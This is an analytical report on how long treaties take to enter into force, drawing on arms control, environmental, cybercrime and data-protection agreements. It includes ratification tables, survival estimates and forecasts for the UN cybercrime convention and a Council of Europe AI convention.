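The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications to take effect, and they could come from any states. When it took effect in April 1997, Russia had not ratified it, although Russia was the only country besides the United States that admitted to having chemical weapons, as RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reported that day. Russia joined later that year, but the convention's lag of 4.3 years would have been the same if it had not.

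### Rules that name or weight states

Six of the agreements either named states that had to ratify or required ratifying states to represent a share of emissions or consumption. Their median wait is 2.3 years, against about three for the ten that required only a set number of ratifications, but six cases are too few to show whether the medians differ. The range of waits among the six, from six months to more than thirty years, is more informative. It suggests that such a rule causes little delay when the essential states already want the treaty, but can block it entirely when they don't.

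The NPT required ratification by three named governments, all of which had offered to act as its depositaries. The test ban treaty named 44 states, several of which had openly objected before it opened for signature. Under Article XIV, as reproduced in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 have ratified it. The article also provides for conferences where ratifying states can discuss how to speed up the treaty's entry into force, but these conferences cannot waive the requirement.

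Even if the nine missing states had all ratified on 5 December 2026, the treaty would not have entered into force until 3 June 2027, so the answer to any question with an earlier deadline is already known to be no. The trend does not favor entry into force by later deadlines either, because Russia revoked its ratification, which reduced the number of required states that have ratified from 36 to 35.

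A unanimity rule is hard to satisfy even when every state favours the treaty. If each of 44 states had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying within some period, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be only 64 per cent. Real states' chances are neither equal nor independent, but a forecaster who thinks each named state is "very likely" to ratify should do this multiplication before calling entry into force likely.

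Weighted rules can create the same kind of veto without naming any country. Kyoto and Paris both required 55 parties and 55 per cent of emissions, yet Kyoto took nearly thirteen times as long to enter into force. UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol* attributes the delay to "a complex ratification process". The difficulty arose mostly because Kyoto counted only industrialised countries' 1990 emissions, of which the United States produced 36.1 per cent. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the other countries accounted for 63.9 per cent, so any of them with more than 8.9 per cent could keep the total below 55. Only Russia, with 17.4 per cent, was that large. It ratified in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force 90 days later.

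The Paris Agreement's emissions threshold was based on global emissions, and no country produced close to the 45 per cent needed to block the treaty alone. China and the United States joined together in September 2016, and the treaty met both conditions for entry into force on 5 October, according to the depositary's notice (UN Treaty Collection, *Paris Agreement*, 2016).

### What joining costs

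The different denominators only partly explain why Paris entered into force faster than Kyoto. Kyoto gave industrialised countries binding emission targets, whereas Paris lets every country choose its own. A government could therefore ratify Paris without having to win domestic support for an internationally negotiated target.

Objections to one part of a treaty can delay the whole, as happened with the Law of the Sea Convention. Most industrialised countries stayed out because of Part XI, its rules for mining the deep seabed. The convention did not get the sixtieth ratification it needed until November 1993, and nearly all of the sixty came from developing countries. In July 1994, four months before the convention took effect, states adopted a further agreement on how to apply Part XI, according to *UNCLOS*, a history by the convention's tribunal (ITLOS). The Ban Amendment had a similar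 problem. It forbids rich countries to export hazardous waste to poorer ones, and some parties on both sides wanted to keep that trade. The parties also disagreed until 2011 about whose acceptances counted towards the required three-quarters.

The United States signed and accepted the mercury convention on the same day, 6 November 2013, and was the first state to join, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention de Minamata sur le mercure*. The US government had concluded that existing American law met the requirements, so it needed neither new legislation nor a Senate vote. The European Union did need a new law. It adopted a mercury regulation on 17 May 2017, and the next day the EU and seven of its members deposited their ratifications. The convention received its fiftieth ratification that same day (UN Environment, 2017), so the EU's legislative timetable did much to determine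 when the treaty took effect.

A treaty can place a heavy burden on its parties and still enter into force quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention was the slowest of the seven arms control treaties in force, and *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), called it the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated, with elaborate verification. But the Montreal Protocol imposed real cuts on a profitable industry and took 1.3 years. The Mine Ban Treaty, which requires parties to destroy their stockpiles, was faster still. The lag depends on the burden on the states whose ratifications are needed to reach the threshold. The Mine Ban Treaty needed forty, and that many states could give up landmines fairly easily.

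### Coalitions formed in advance

The Mine Ban Treaty's supporters organised before there was a text to sign. Canada convened governments that already wanted a ban and negotiated outside the Conference on Disarmament, where any one state could have stopped the talks. More than 120 states signed in the first two days. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified on the first day, and the fortieth ratification came within ten months, according to the French edition of the depositary's record, the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention sur l'interdiction de l'emploi, du stockage, de la production*.

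Norway helped lead the talks on cluster munitions in a similar way. The Convention on Cluster Munitions needed only 30 ratifications and had them by 16 February 2010, just over 14 months after it opened for signature. Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Treaty Enters Into Force* (2010) reported 39 ratifications and 108 signatures by the time the convention took effect that August.

The nuclear ban also had a coalition behind it, but took 3.1 years to collect the 50 ratifications it needed, while the Arms Trade Treaty collected the same number in 1.3 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* traces the ban to the Humanitarian Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons. One difference between the two coalitions is their membership. Of the 18 states that ratified the Arms Trade Treaty together in April 2014, 17 were EU members, but only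 three EU members (Austria, Ireland and Malta) have joined the nuclear ban. Most other EU members are in NATO, which relies on nuclear weapons.

According to the depositary's lists, states that signed the Arms Trade Treaty or the nuclear ban on its opening day have been more likely to ratify than states that signed later. Of the 67 states that signed the Arms Trade Treaty on its opening day, 64 (96 per cent) have ratified, compared with 41 of the 63 (65 per cent) that signed later. Signing closed after 18 months, so the later group has had almost as much time to ratify. The gap is smaller for the nuclear ban. The UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, whose latest entries date from September 2024, lists ratifications by 41 of 50 opening-day signatories (82 per cent) and 28 of 44 later ones (64 per cent).

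Governments that sign a treaty on the first day tend to be those that wanted it and helped write it. Signing early doesn't cause them to ratify, but forecasters can still use the list of first-day signatories, which is public and predicts later ratifications better than the total number of signatures does. The governments that organise for a ban are often the ones with the least to give up, so it is harder to separate the effect of their coalition from the effect of having little to lose.

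### The gap between signature and ratification

A treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, even if many signatories have not. In April 2026, Sánchez García and colleagues used the Alva Myrdal Centre's data to measure this gap as the share of a treaty's signatories that have not ratified it. The largest gaps included 28 per cent for the nuclear ban, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty.

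The team found no significant relationship between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, and the team suggests that credible checks may build confidence. It concludes that a treaty's design is a very weak guide to whether states will follow through, and that domestic politics probably matters more. It bases the second conclusion on existing literature and individual cases, not on the data. Its main example is the United States, where a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. In China, the team argues, delay comes more from strategic calculation and from bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies.

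The finding about design does not cover the entry-into-force rule, which the team did not test and which has kept the test ban out of force. The gap between signatures and ratifications does not reflect that problem. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, a count from before Tonga's ratification in July 2026. The test ban is the slowest treaty in the table, but its gap of 5 per cent is one of the smaller ones.

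Some of the counts also need correcting. The team calculated 21 unratified signatures for the nuclear ban by subtracting all parties from all signatories, but four of the parties (the Cook Islands, Mongolia, Niue and Sri Lanka) acceded without signing. A state-by-state count of the UN list gives 25 unratified signatures out of 94, so the ratification rate is about 73 per cent, not the 78 per cent that the team's figures imply. For the Arms Trade Treaty, the team's 143 "signatories" appear to include 13 states that acceded. The UN record, which runs to at least February 2026, lists 130 signatories, of which 25 (19 per cent) have not ratified.

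These gaps between signatures and ratifications are hard to compare across treaties of different ages. A signatory that hasn't ratified is a censored case, because it may still do so. The gaps for the Outer Space Treaty and the nuclear ban are nearly equal, but the first opened in 1967 and the second in 2017, so the older treaty's remaining signatories have had five more decades to ratify. Some states do ratify very late. Poland ratified the Mine Ban Treaty 15 years after signing it, and the Marshall Islands took 27 years. When the Marshall Islands ratified in March 2025, all 133 signatories had done so.

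## How long cybercrime and data-protection treaties take to enter into force

Treaties about computers and data have mostly been slower to take effect than the arms control and environmental agreements above. Four of the seven main ones are in force.

| Treaty | Opened | Threshold | In force | Lag (years) | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 (personal data) | 28 Jan 1981 | 5 Council of Europe members, then three to four months | 1 Oct 1985 | 4.7 | 55 (2019) |
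| Budapest Convention (cybercrime) | 23 Nov 2001 | 5, including 3 Council of Europe members, then three to four months | 1 Jul 2004 | 2.6 | 84 (14 Oct 2026) |
| First Budapest protocol (online racism) | 28 Jan 2003 | 5, then three to four months | 1 Mar 2006 | 3.1 | 38 (2 Jun 2026) |
| Malabo Convention (cybersecurity and personal data) | 27 Jun 2014 (adopted) | 15 African Union members, then 30 days | 8 Jun 2023 | 8.9 | 15 (Jun 2023) |
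| 108+ (amends Convention 108) | 10 Oct 2018 | All parties to Convention 108, or 38 after five years | Not in force on 24 Nov 2026 | 8.1 so far | 34 (24 Nov 2026) |
| Second Budapest protocol (electronic evidence) | 12 May 2022 | 5, then three to four months | Not in force on 2 Jun 2026 | 4.1 so far | 4 (2 Jun 2026) |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | 25 Oct 2025 | 40, then 90 days | Not in force on 4 Dec 2026 | 1.1 so far | 3 (4 Dec 2026) |

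The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) gives the counts for the Budapest protocols. The dates and thresholds for Convention 108, the first Budapest protocol and the Malabo Convention are the generally published ones, as are the thresholds for the other two Budapest treaties.

The Kaplan-Meier estimates for these seven agreements are 17 per cent in force within three years and 56 per cent within five, compared with 53 and 76 per cent for the 17 earlier agreements. Seven cases are too few to establish that digital treaties are inherently slower, and the three-year figure would double if the first Budapest protocol had taken effect about a month sooner.

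Of the treaties in this section that have entered into force, the Malabo Convention took the longest, although it needed ratification by only 15 of the African Union's 55 members. It covers electronic commerce, data protection and cybercrime, which may have slowed ratification because governments had to be ready to legislate on all three.

### The Budapest Convention, year by year

The Budapest Convention requires its parties to criminalize hacking, computer fraud and similar acts, and to help one another obtain electronic evidence. The chart below shows how many states ratified or acceded each year. The data come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*, a government register that repeats the depositary's dates, and from the Council of Europe's list of recent accessions. Each filled circle represents a Council of Europe member, and each open circle represents another state.

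| Year | New ratifications and accessions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | ●● | 2 |
| 2003 | ●● | 4 |
| 2004 | ●●●● | 8 |
| 2005 | ●●● | 11 |
| 2006 | ●●●●●●○ | 18 |
| 2007 | ●●● | 21 |
| 2008 | ●● | 23 |
| 2009 | ●●● | 26 |
| 2010 | ●●●● | 30 |
| 2011 | ●● | 32 |
| 2012 | ●●●●○○ | 38 |
| 2013 | ●○○ | 41 |
| 2014 | ●●○ | 44 |
| 2015 | ●○○ | 47 |
| 2016 | ●●○○ | 51 |
| 2017 | ●●○○○ | 56 |
| 2018 | ○○○○○○ | 62 |
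| 2019 | ●○ | 64 |
| 2020 | ○ | 65 |
| 2021 | ● | 66 |
| 2022 | ○○ | 68 |
| 2023 | ○ | 69 |
| 2024 | ○○○○○○○○ | 77 |
| 2025 | ○○○○ | 81 |
| 2026 (to 14 October) | ○○○ | 84 |

Five ratifications, from Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania, brought the convention into force. None of the large European economies was among them, with France ratifying in 2006, Germany in 2009 and the United Kingdom in 2011. Of the thirty states that signed on the opening day, half had ratified after five and a half years, Sweden took more than 19 years, and South Africa still hasn't ratified.

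Through 2011, the United States was the only state from outside the Council of Europe to join the treaty. Since then, 38 of the 52 states that joined have come from outside the Council, most of them from Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. Ireland is now the only one of the Council's 46 members that hasn't ratified, so nearly all new parties will have to come from outside it.

A state that is not a Council of Europe member and didn't help draft the convention needs an invitation before it can accede, which makes invitations an unusually good leading indicator for forecasters. Thirteen states held invitations on 2 June 2026, most with an expiry date. Two of them, Seychelles and Kazakhstan, acceded in September and October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. But an invitation does not guarantee accession. Trinidad and Tobago's was due to expire in October, and *Recent Changes for Treaties*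 (2026), the monthly notice from the Council of Europe's treaty office, shows no accession by the country that month.

The convention legally bound only 82 of the 84 states on 5 December 2026. It binds a new member only after the same wait of three to four months, so it will not bind Seychelles until 1 January 2027 or Kazakhstan until 1 February.

### A low threshold and a slow protocol

The second Budapest protocol is an exception to the rule of thumb that treaties with low thresholds enter into force quickly. It needs only five ratifications, and 52 states have signed it. Serbia and Japan ratified in 2023, but the third ratification, Hungary's, came only in February 2026, as the Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX* (2026) reported. Costa Rica followed in April. The treaty office's notices for September, October and early November list no fifth ratification. Even a fifth ratification on 5 December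 2026 would not have brought the protocol into force before 1 April 2027.

The protocol's legal requirements probably explain the delay. It lets investigators in one country request subscriber information directly from a service provider in another, and it sets up rapid cooperation in emergencies, according to the Council of Europe's *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2026). Many states have to change their criminal procedure before they can ratify. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that between 30 and 40 countries are reforming their laws in line with the protocol. If most of them finish, ratifications could come quickly, but four years of experience suggest that such reforms can take a long time.

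### Why 108+ is still waiting

In 1981, Convention 108 set out basic principles for handling personal data. The amending protocol, 108+, updates the convention and requires every party to have an independent data-protection authority with powers to investigate and impose sanctions. Under Article 37, the protocol takes effect once every party to Convention 108 has ratified it (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2018). If that hasn't happened within five years of its opening for signature, 38 ratifications are enough, but the protocol then applies only among the states that have ratified it.

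Drafters of an amendment have a reason to want every party to ratify it, because otherwise two versions of the treaty operate side by side. The Basel Ban Amendment, which took 24 years to enter into force, also had a demanding rule, but the protocol amending Convention 108 required ratification by all 55 parties, which gave each of them a veto. Nine parties have never signed the protocol, including Denmark, Mexico and Türkiye, and another 12 have signed without ratifying, including Russia and the United Kingdom. Since October 2023, a fallback rule has allowed the protocol to enter into force with 38 ratifications.

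The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* lists the dates of the first 33 ratifications. There were two in 2019, eight in 2020, five each in 2021 and 2022, and 11 in 2023, when governments may have been aiming for the five-year date. No state ratified in 2024. Greece and Monaco ratified in March 2025, and Moldova became the 34th in May 2026.

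Governments have ratified 108+ faster than they ratified the Budapest Convention. The next table shows how many ratifications the four digital treaties with the best ratification records had at the same age.

| Time since opening | Budapest Convention | 108+ | Second Budapest protocol | UN convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 years | 3 | 8 | 2 | – |
| 4 years | 11 | 19 | 4 | – |
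| 8 years | 26 | 34 | – | – |

If 108+ had shared Budapest's threshold of five, it would have entered into force on 1 October 2020, two years after it opened for signature. Budapest would have had to wait eleven years, until Australia's accession on 30 November 2012, if its threshold had been 38. So the long wait for 108+ is poor evidence that governments dislike it.

An estimate of about 40 per cent seems reasonable for the chance that Convention 108+ gets its four missing ratifications by the end of 2028. If ratifications arrive at random but at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the chance of at least four more by then is 97 per cent at the average rate since 2018, about four a year. At the rate since January 2024, about one a year, it is roughly 17 per cent. The recent rate deserves more weight, because the governments that found ratification easy have already done it. But seven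 of the 12 signatories that haven't ratified are EU members, which already apply strict data-protection law and so have little to change. The Dutch register lists a parliamentary paper for the Netherlands' approval of 108+ but no approval act. Looking for similar bills in each of the seven could improve the forecast beyond what the two averages allow.

Governments can't speed up the protocol's entry into force by ratifying only part of it, because Article 39 forbids reservations. But a government can declare that it will apply the protocol provisionally before it takes effect, with other governments that have made the same declaration.

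### The UN convention after 13 months

Russia first pushed for the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Like the Budapest Convention, it defines offences and helps states share electronic evidence, but any state can join without an invitation. It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Mishra's *Sixty-five nations sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* reported 65 signatories on the opening day. The depositary's list, the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, has 72 signatures dated 25 or 26 October, including the European Union's.

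The UN Cybercrime Convention had 79 signatures by mid-July 2026 and 82 by early September. Another 13 governments signed between 22 and 25 September, while leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, bringing the total to 95, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. By 4 December it had 96 signatures and three ratifications, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States has not signed. The convention closes for signature on 31 December 2026, which may prompt a last few governments to sign, but the deadline does not affect ratification, and states that miss it can still accede.

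Qatar ratified the UN convention on 4 February 2026, Azerbaijan on 15 April and Viet Nam on 17 April. All three had signed on the opening day, and all three ratified with reservations. Viet Nam's president signed the ratification decision on the same day that the country's ambassador deposited the instrument in New York, according to Việt Nam News. Few countries move that fast. The Netherlands passed its law approving the Budapest Convention in 2006, deposited its instrument that November and became a party the following March. A parliament's approval of the UN convention therefore doesn't add to the count of three until the country deposits its instrument. Ratification by the EU wouldn't bring the convention closer to the required 40 either, because under Article 65 the EU's instrument doesn't count in addition to those of its members.

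The UN cybercrime convention's three ratifications in 13 months are a normal start for a cybercrime treaty, and slightly better than the Budapest Convention's. Older UN crime conventions started faster. By the generally published dates, the 2000 convention against organised crime had about six ratifications at the same age, and the 2003 convention against corruption had about 15. The organised crime convention is the more useful comparison because it also needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. The remaining 34 or so came in the next year and a half, and it took effect after 2.8 years. On the same schedule, the cybercrime convention would enter into force in August 2028. At the Budapest Convention's pace, it would not reach 40 ratifications until 2037.

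The convention needs its fortieth ratification by 2 October 2028 to be in force by the end of that year. That means 37 more ratifications in 22 months, or about 1.7 a month, compared with about one every four months so far. This is possible, since countries ratified the organised crime convention at slightly more than 1.7 a month in its second and third years.

The UN Cybercrime Convention has perhaps a 30 per cent chance of entering into force by the end of 2028. The 84 states that have joined the Budapest Convention already have a working treaty for the same purpose, so they can wait. Governments also disagree about whether to expand the UN convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes Chinese and Russian proposals for a protocol that would add many offences, including spreading false information with AI in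 China's draft and "extremism" in Russia's. The EU, Norway and the United Kingdom want proof of a gap before adding anything. In January 2026, states also failed to agree on rules for the conference of parties, mainly because of disagreement over the role of civil society. A cautious government might wait to see how these disputes end before asking its parliament to approve the convention.

### The closest comparisons for an AI convention

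The Council of Europe's AI convention follows the Budapest Convention's formula for entry into force, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and then a wait of three to four months. The natural reference class is therefore the Council's other digital treaties with a threshold of five. Four are in the table above, and the fifth is the 2001 protocol to Convention 108 on supervisory authorities and data transfers. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* shows that the protocol opened in November 2001 and took effect on 1 July 2004, the same day as the Budapest Convention.

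None of these five treaties took effect in less than two and a half years. Two were in force within three years and three within four. With the uniform prior used earlier, the estimated chance of entry into force is 43 per cent by three years (95 per cent interval 12 to 78) and 57 per cent by four (22 to 88). These intervals are wide, and the estimate can change considerably with how much a treaty requires of governments, as the second Budapest protocol shows. An AI convention should take effect faster than that protocol if governments can rely on existing laws, but it could be as slow if it requires new regulators or powers.

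Convention 108 and 108+ are the closest in content to the Council's AI treaty, since they also set rights-based principles for a technology and leave each state to write the detailed law. The ratification dates for 108+ are more useful than its overall delay because they show that five European governments ratified a modern text of this kind within 20 months, though many others needed several years more. Malabo and the UN convention are weaker guides to the Council's AI treaty because they involved different groups of states and required more ratifications. The UN crime conventions would be a better starting point for estimating how long a global AI treaty negotiated at the United Nations would take to enter into force.

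The Budapest Convention is the best guide to participation by states outside Europe. Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States helped draft it and signed on the first day. The United States ratified after 4.9 years, Japan after 10.6 and Canada after 13.6. South Africa has still not ratified after 25 years.

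## States that stay out and obligations that members exclude

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bomblets over a wide area, has 112 parties, more than half of the world's states. Many bomblets fail to explode and can kill people years later. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) names five states that used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. None of them is a party. A count of parties gives a state that never owned the weapon as much weight as one that uses it often, so it tends to overstate a treaty's reach.

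### Weighted coverage

Weighted coverage corrects for this:

W = Σ wᵢ × bᵢ

Here wᵢ is state i's share of the regulated activity, and the shares add up to 1. The term bᵢ is 1 if the treaty binds that state and 0 otherwise. A state should count as bound only if the treaty's main obligation applies to it. China ratified the Kyoto Protocol, for example, but the protocol set emission targets only for industrialised countries, so China's bᵢ is 0 in a calculation about targets.

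The Montreal Protocol required a minimum weighted coverage before it could enter into force. UNEP recorded signatures from only 24 countries and the European Economic Community. Ratification by 7 per cent of the UN's 159 members was enough to bring it into force, but the two-thirds consumption rule meant that W was at least 0.67 from the first day. Every UN member has since joined, so coverage is now close to 100 per cent by either measure. They joined partly because the protocol restricted trade with non-parties. A country that couldn't make the controlled chemicals itself risked losing its supply by staying out, according to the encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol*.

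For cluster munitions, the answer depends on what the forecaster weights.

| Weighted by | Share held by parties |
|---|---|
| States (112 of 197) | 57% |
| Countries that have ever produced the weapons (17 of 35, in 2025) | 49% |
| Submunitions stockpiled before the campaign for a ban | under 18% |
| Countries that still produce them or have not ruled it out (0 of 18, in 2026) | 0% |
| Confirmed users, mid-2025 to mid-2026 (0 of 5) | 0% |

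The stockpile figure combines two estimates. ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual survey by the coalition that campaigned for the ban, estimates that 94 countries once held more than a billion submunitions. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) puts the number destroyed by 42 parties at 179 million. The 2026 producer count comes from Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026), which lists 18 producers, including the United States, China, Russia and India.

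The two zeros somewhat understate the treaty's reach. A party that stops producing cluster munitions drops off the list of current producers, so a treaty that every party obeyed would always score zero. Shares from before the treaty avoid this problem, which is a good reason to use a base year, as the Montreal Protocol does. On that basis, the stockpile figure is the best of the five. Even by that figure, more than four-fifths of the weapons were in states that the treaty doesn't bind.

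Setting bᵢ to 0 for every non-party also ignores any indirect influence the treaty has on them. ICBL-CMC reports that the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016 and Singapore's only manufacturer stopped in 2015, partly because investors kept asking about them. Neither country had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. But the United States kept its stockpile, and between July 2023 and October 2024 it announced seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine.

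### The United States: signing without ratifying

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. In December 2012, the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favor of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, five votes short of two-thirds.

The earlier tables include eleven treaties that the United States signed and that needed the Senate's consent. It ratified five of them, after delays of 0.6 years (Montreal Protocol), 1.7 (NPT), 3.0 (Biological Weapons Convention), 4.3 (Chemical Weapons Convention) and 4.9 (Budapest Convention). The other six were still unratified in December 2026:

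| Signed, not ratified | Years since US signature |
|---|---|
| Basel Convention | 36.7 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 30.2 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 28.1 |
| Stockholm Convention | 25.5 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 13.2 |
| High seas treaty | 3.2 |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate for these eleven treaties is a 48 per cent chance of American ratification within five years of signature. The United States has not ratified any of the five that were still unratified after five years. But it has ratified some human rights treaties long after signing them, taking 6.5 years for the Convention against Torture, 14.7 for the covenant on civil and political rights, 28 for the convention on racial discrimination and almost 40 for the Genocide Convention.

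The two-thirds rule explains only some of these cases. The test ban is the only one of the six that the Senate voted down. President Clinton never sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate. The Senate consented to the Basel Convention in 1992, but Congress has never passed the law needed to carry it out. In 2019 the Trump administration told the UN that the United States would not become a party to the Arms Trade Treaty. For any treaty the United States has signed, a forecaster should therefore ask whether the president has sent it to the Senate, whether it needs new legislation, and whether 67 senators would support it.

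Presidents can avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement, which is equally binding in international law. Some of these agreements rest on an ordinary act of Congress, others on existing statutes or the president's own powers. Between 1939 and 1989, the United States concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, according to a study prepared for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, so about 94 per cent were executive agreements. Most of those were routine and bilateral, but the United States also joined the mercury convention and the Paris Agreement this way, each within five months of signing.

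This route works best when American law already meets the treaty's requirements, as it did for mercury. If the treaty needs new legislation, the president still depends on Congress. An agreement that never needed broad support in the Senate may also be easier to abandon. The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, most recently in January 2026.

### China and Russia on the same treaties

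The table below gives the year each of the three powers ratified or acceded, based on generally published dates. A dash means the state has not signed.

| Treaty | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1970 | 1992 | 1970 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | 1984 | 1975 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 1997 | 1997 |
| Test ban (not in force) | signed | signed | 2000, revoked 2023 |
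| Mine Ban Treaty | – | – | – |
| Cluster munitions | – | – | – |
| Arms Trade Treaty | signed | 2020 | – |
| Nuclear ban | – | – | – |
| Law of the Sea | – | 1996 | 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1988 | 1991 | 1988 |
| Basel Convention | signed | 1991 | 1995 |
| Kyoto Protocol | signed | 2002 | 2004 |
| Stockholm Convention | signed | 2004 | 2011 |
| Minamata Convention | 2013 | 2016 | signed |
| Paris Agreement | 2016, left | 2016 | 2019 |
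| High seas treaty | signed | 2025 | – |
| Budapest Convention | 2006 | – | – |
| UN cybercrime convention (not in force) | – | signed | signed |

Of the 16 treaties in force, China is a party to twelve, Russia to nine and the United States to six. All three are parties to only four: the NPT, the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and the Montreal Protocol. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance that a prominent treaty in force binds all three is 28 per cent (95 per cent interval 10 to 50). This is a reasonable first value for P(K | F) when a treaty's purpose depends on these powers. The estimate matters for frontier AI because a few countries hold most of the computing power.

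China has ratified a larger share of the treaties it signed in this group than the United States has. China signed ten and ratified eight, while the United States signed 13 and ratified or accepted seven. But China's obligations were often lighter. It had no emission target under the Kyoto Protocol, and ten extra years to meet the Montreal Protocol's limits because it was a developing country.

The three powers have all stayed out of the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, which other governments negotiated without them. But all three joined another demanding treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes intrusive inspections. One difference is that they had helped negotiate that convention and could expect it to bind their rivals too.

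Even a treaty's sponsor may be slow to join, or join only in part. Russia started the campaign for the UN cybercrime convention but was not among the three states that had ratified it by 4 December 2026. *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, an August explainer from the independent Russian outlet Meduza, reported that the government planned to submit the convention to parliament by the end of the year, with reservations whose content was still unknown. Russia also helped prepare the Budapest Convention but never signed it.

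### Whether one ratification prompts others

If one great power's ratification makes others more likely to ratify, a forecaster who multiplies their separate chances of ratifying will underestimate the chance that they all join. Campbell, Marrs and colleagues (2019), in *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics*, looked for such effects in environmental treaties that were open to states worldwide between 1972 and 2000. Their statistical model estimates how much each state's ratification raises or lowers the chance that each other state ratifies the same treaty within three years, and it allows for links between treaties.

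Most pairs of states showed no influence either way. Where one state's ratification did make another's more likely, the two states tended to have economies of similar size. The estimated links ran from Britain to France, from Iceland to Norway and from the United States to Mexico. The team also used the model to estimate what would have happened if the United States had not ratified the UN climate convention in 1992. In that scenario, Russia's chance of ratifying by 2000 fell from 85 per cent to about 40 per cent. The team found no significant direct link between the two countries, so this effect must have passed through other states.

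The 45-point difference is a poor basis for forecasts. The results are correlations, as the paper acknowledges, and two states may ratify together because both are preparing for the same summit. The network model fits past ratifications far better than a standard regression does, but it predicts later ones about equally well or only slightly better.

The regional evidence is also mixed. The paper concludes that states are less likely to ratify after others on their continent have done so, because the discouraging links in the network occur more often between neighbours. But in the standard regression on the same data, states were more likely to ratify when more states in their region had. A neighbour's ratification alone is therefore a poor reason to raise or lower a forecast.

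Direct evidence that governments are coordinating is more useful. China and the United States deposited their ratifications of the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day, 25 April 1997, and joined the Paris Agreement together in 2016. If two powers are openly negotiating a joint step, a forecaster can treat their ratifications as nearly a single event.

### How common reservations are

A party to a treaty may still have excluded the clause that matters most. How often this happens depends heavily on the field, because drafters in some fields rarely allow it. All eight environmental treaties in the table above forbid reservations, although the law of the sea convention and the high seas treaty allow those that another article expressly permits. Five of the eight arms control treaties also forbid reservations, at least to their main articles. Of the other three, the NPT and the Biological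 Weapons Convention don't mention reservations, and the Arms Trade Treaty permits those compatible with its object and purpose. The Budapest Convention forbids all reservations except those it lists, while the UN cybercrime convention has no general ban.

Human rights treaties usually allow reservations, and states often make them. In November 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee counted 150 reservations to the covenant on civil and political rights, made by 46 of its 127 parties. Those 46 states were 36 per cent of the parties and averaged just over three reservations each. These figures do not measure severity, because a reservation on a technical point about prison administration counts the same as a refusal to end the execution of minors.

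Forbidding reservations does not seem to keep membership small. The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties and the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193. But many treaties that forbid reservations offer flexibility in other ways, such as allowing longer deadlines or letting each state set its own targets. The law of the sea convention, for example, lets a party opt out of compulsory settlement for disputes about maritime boundaries and military activities, and China and Russia have both done so.

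A state can also weaken a treaty through its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the US Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent. One of them bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. The US law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Neither the Senate's conditions nor this power of refusal would appear in the depositary's list of reservations.

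### The first three parties to ratify the UN cybercrime convention

All three states that have ratified the UN Convention against Cybercrime did so with reservations. The Dutch Treaty Database reproduces their statements, and the convention's text shows which of them it provides for.

| State | Provision | Effect | Provided for in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Article 63(2), disputes between states | No compulsory referral to the International Court of Justice | Yes |
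| Azerbaijan | Article 7, illegal access | A crime only if the offender breaches security measures with dishonest intent | Yes |
| Azerbaijan | Article 9, damaging data | A crime only if it causes serious harm | Yes |
| Azerbaijan | Article 11, hacking tools | Minor cases are lesser violations; sale of stolen passwords stays a crime | Yes |
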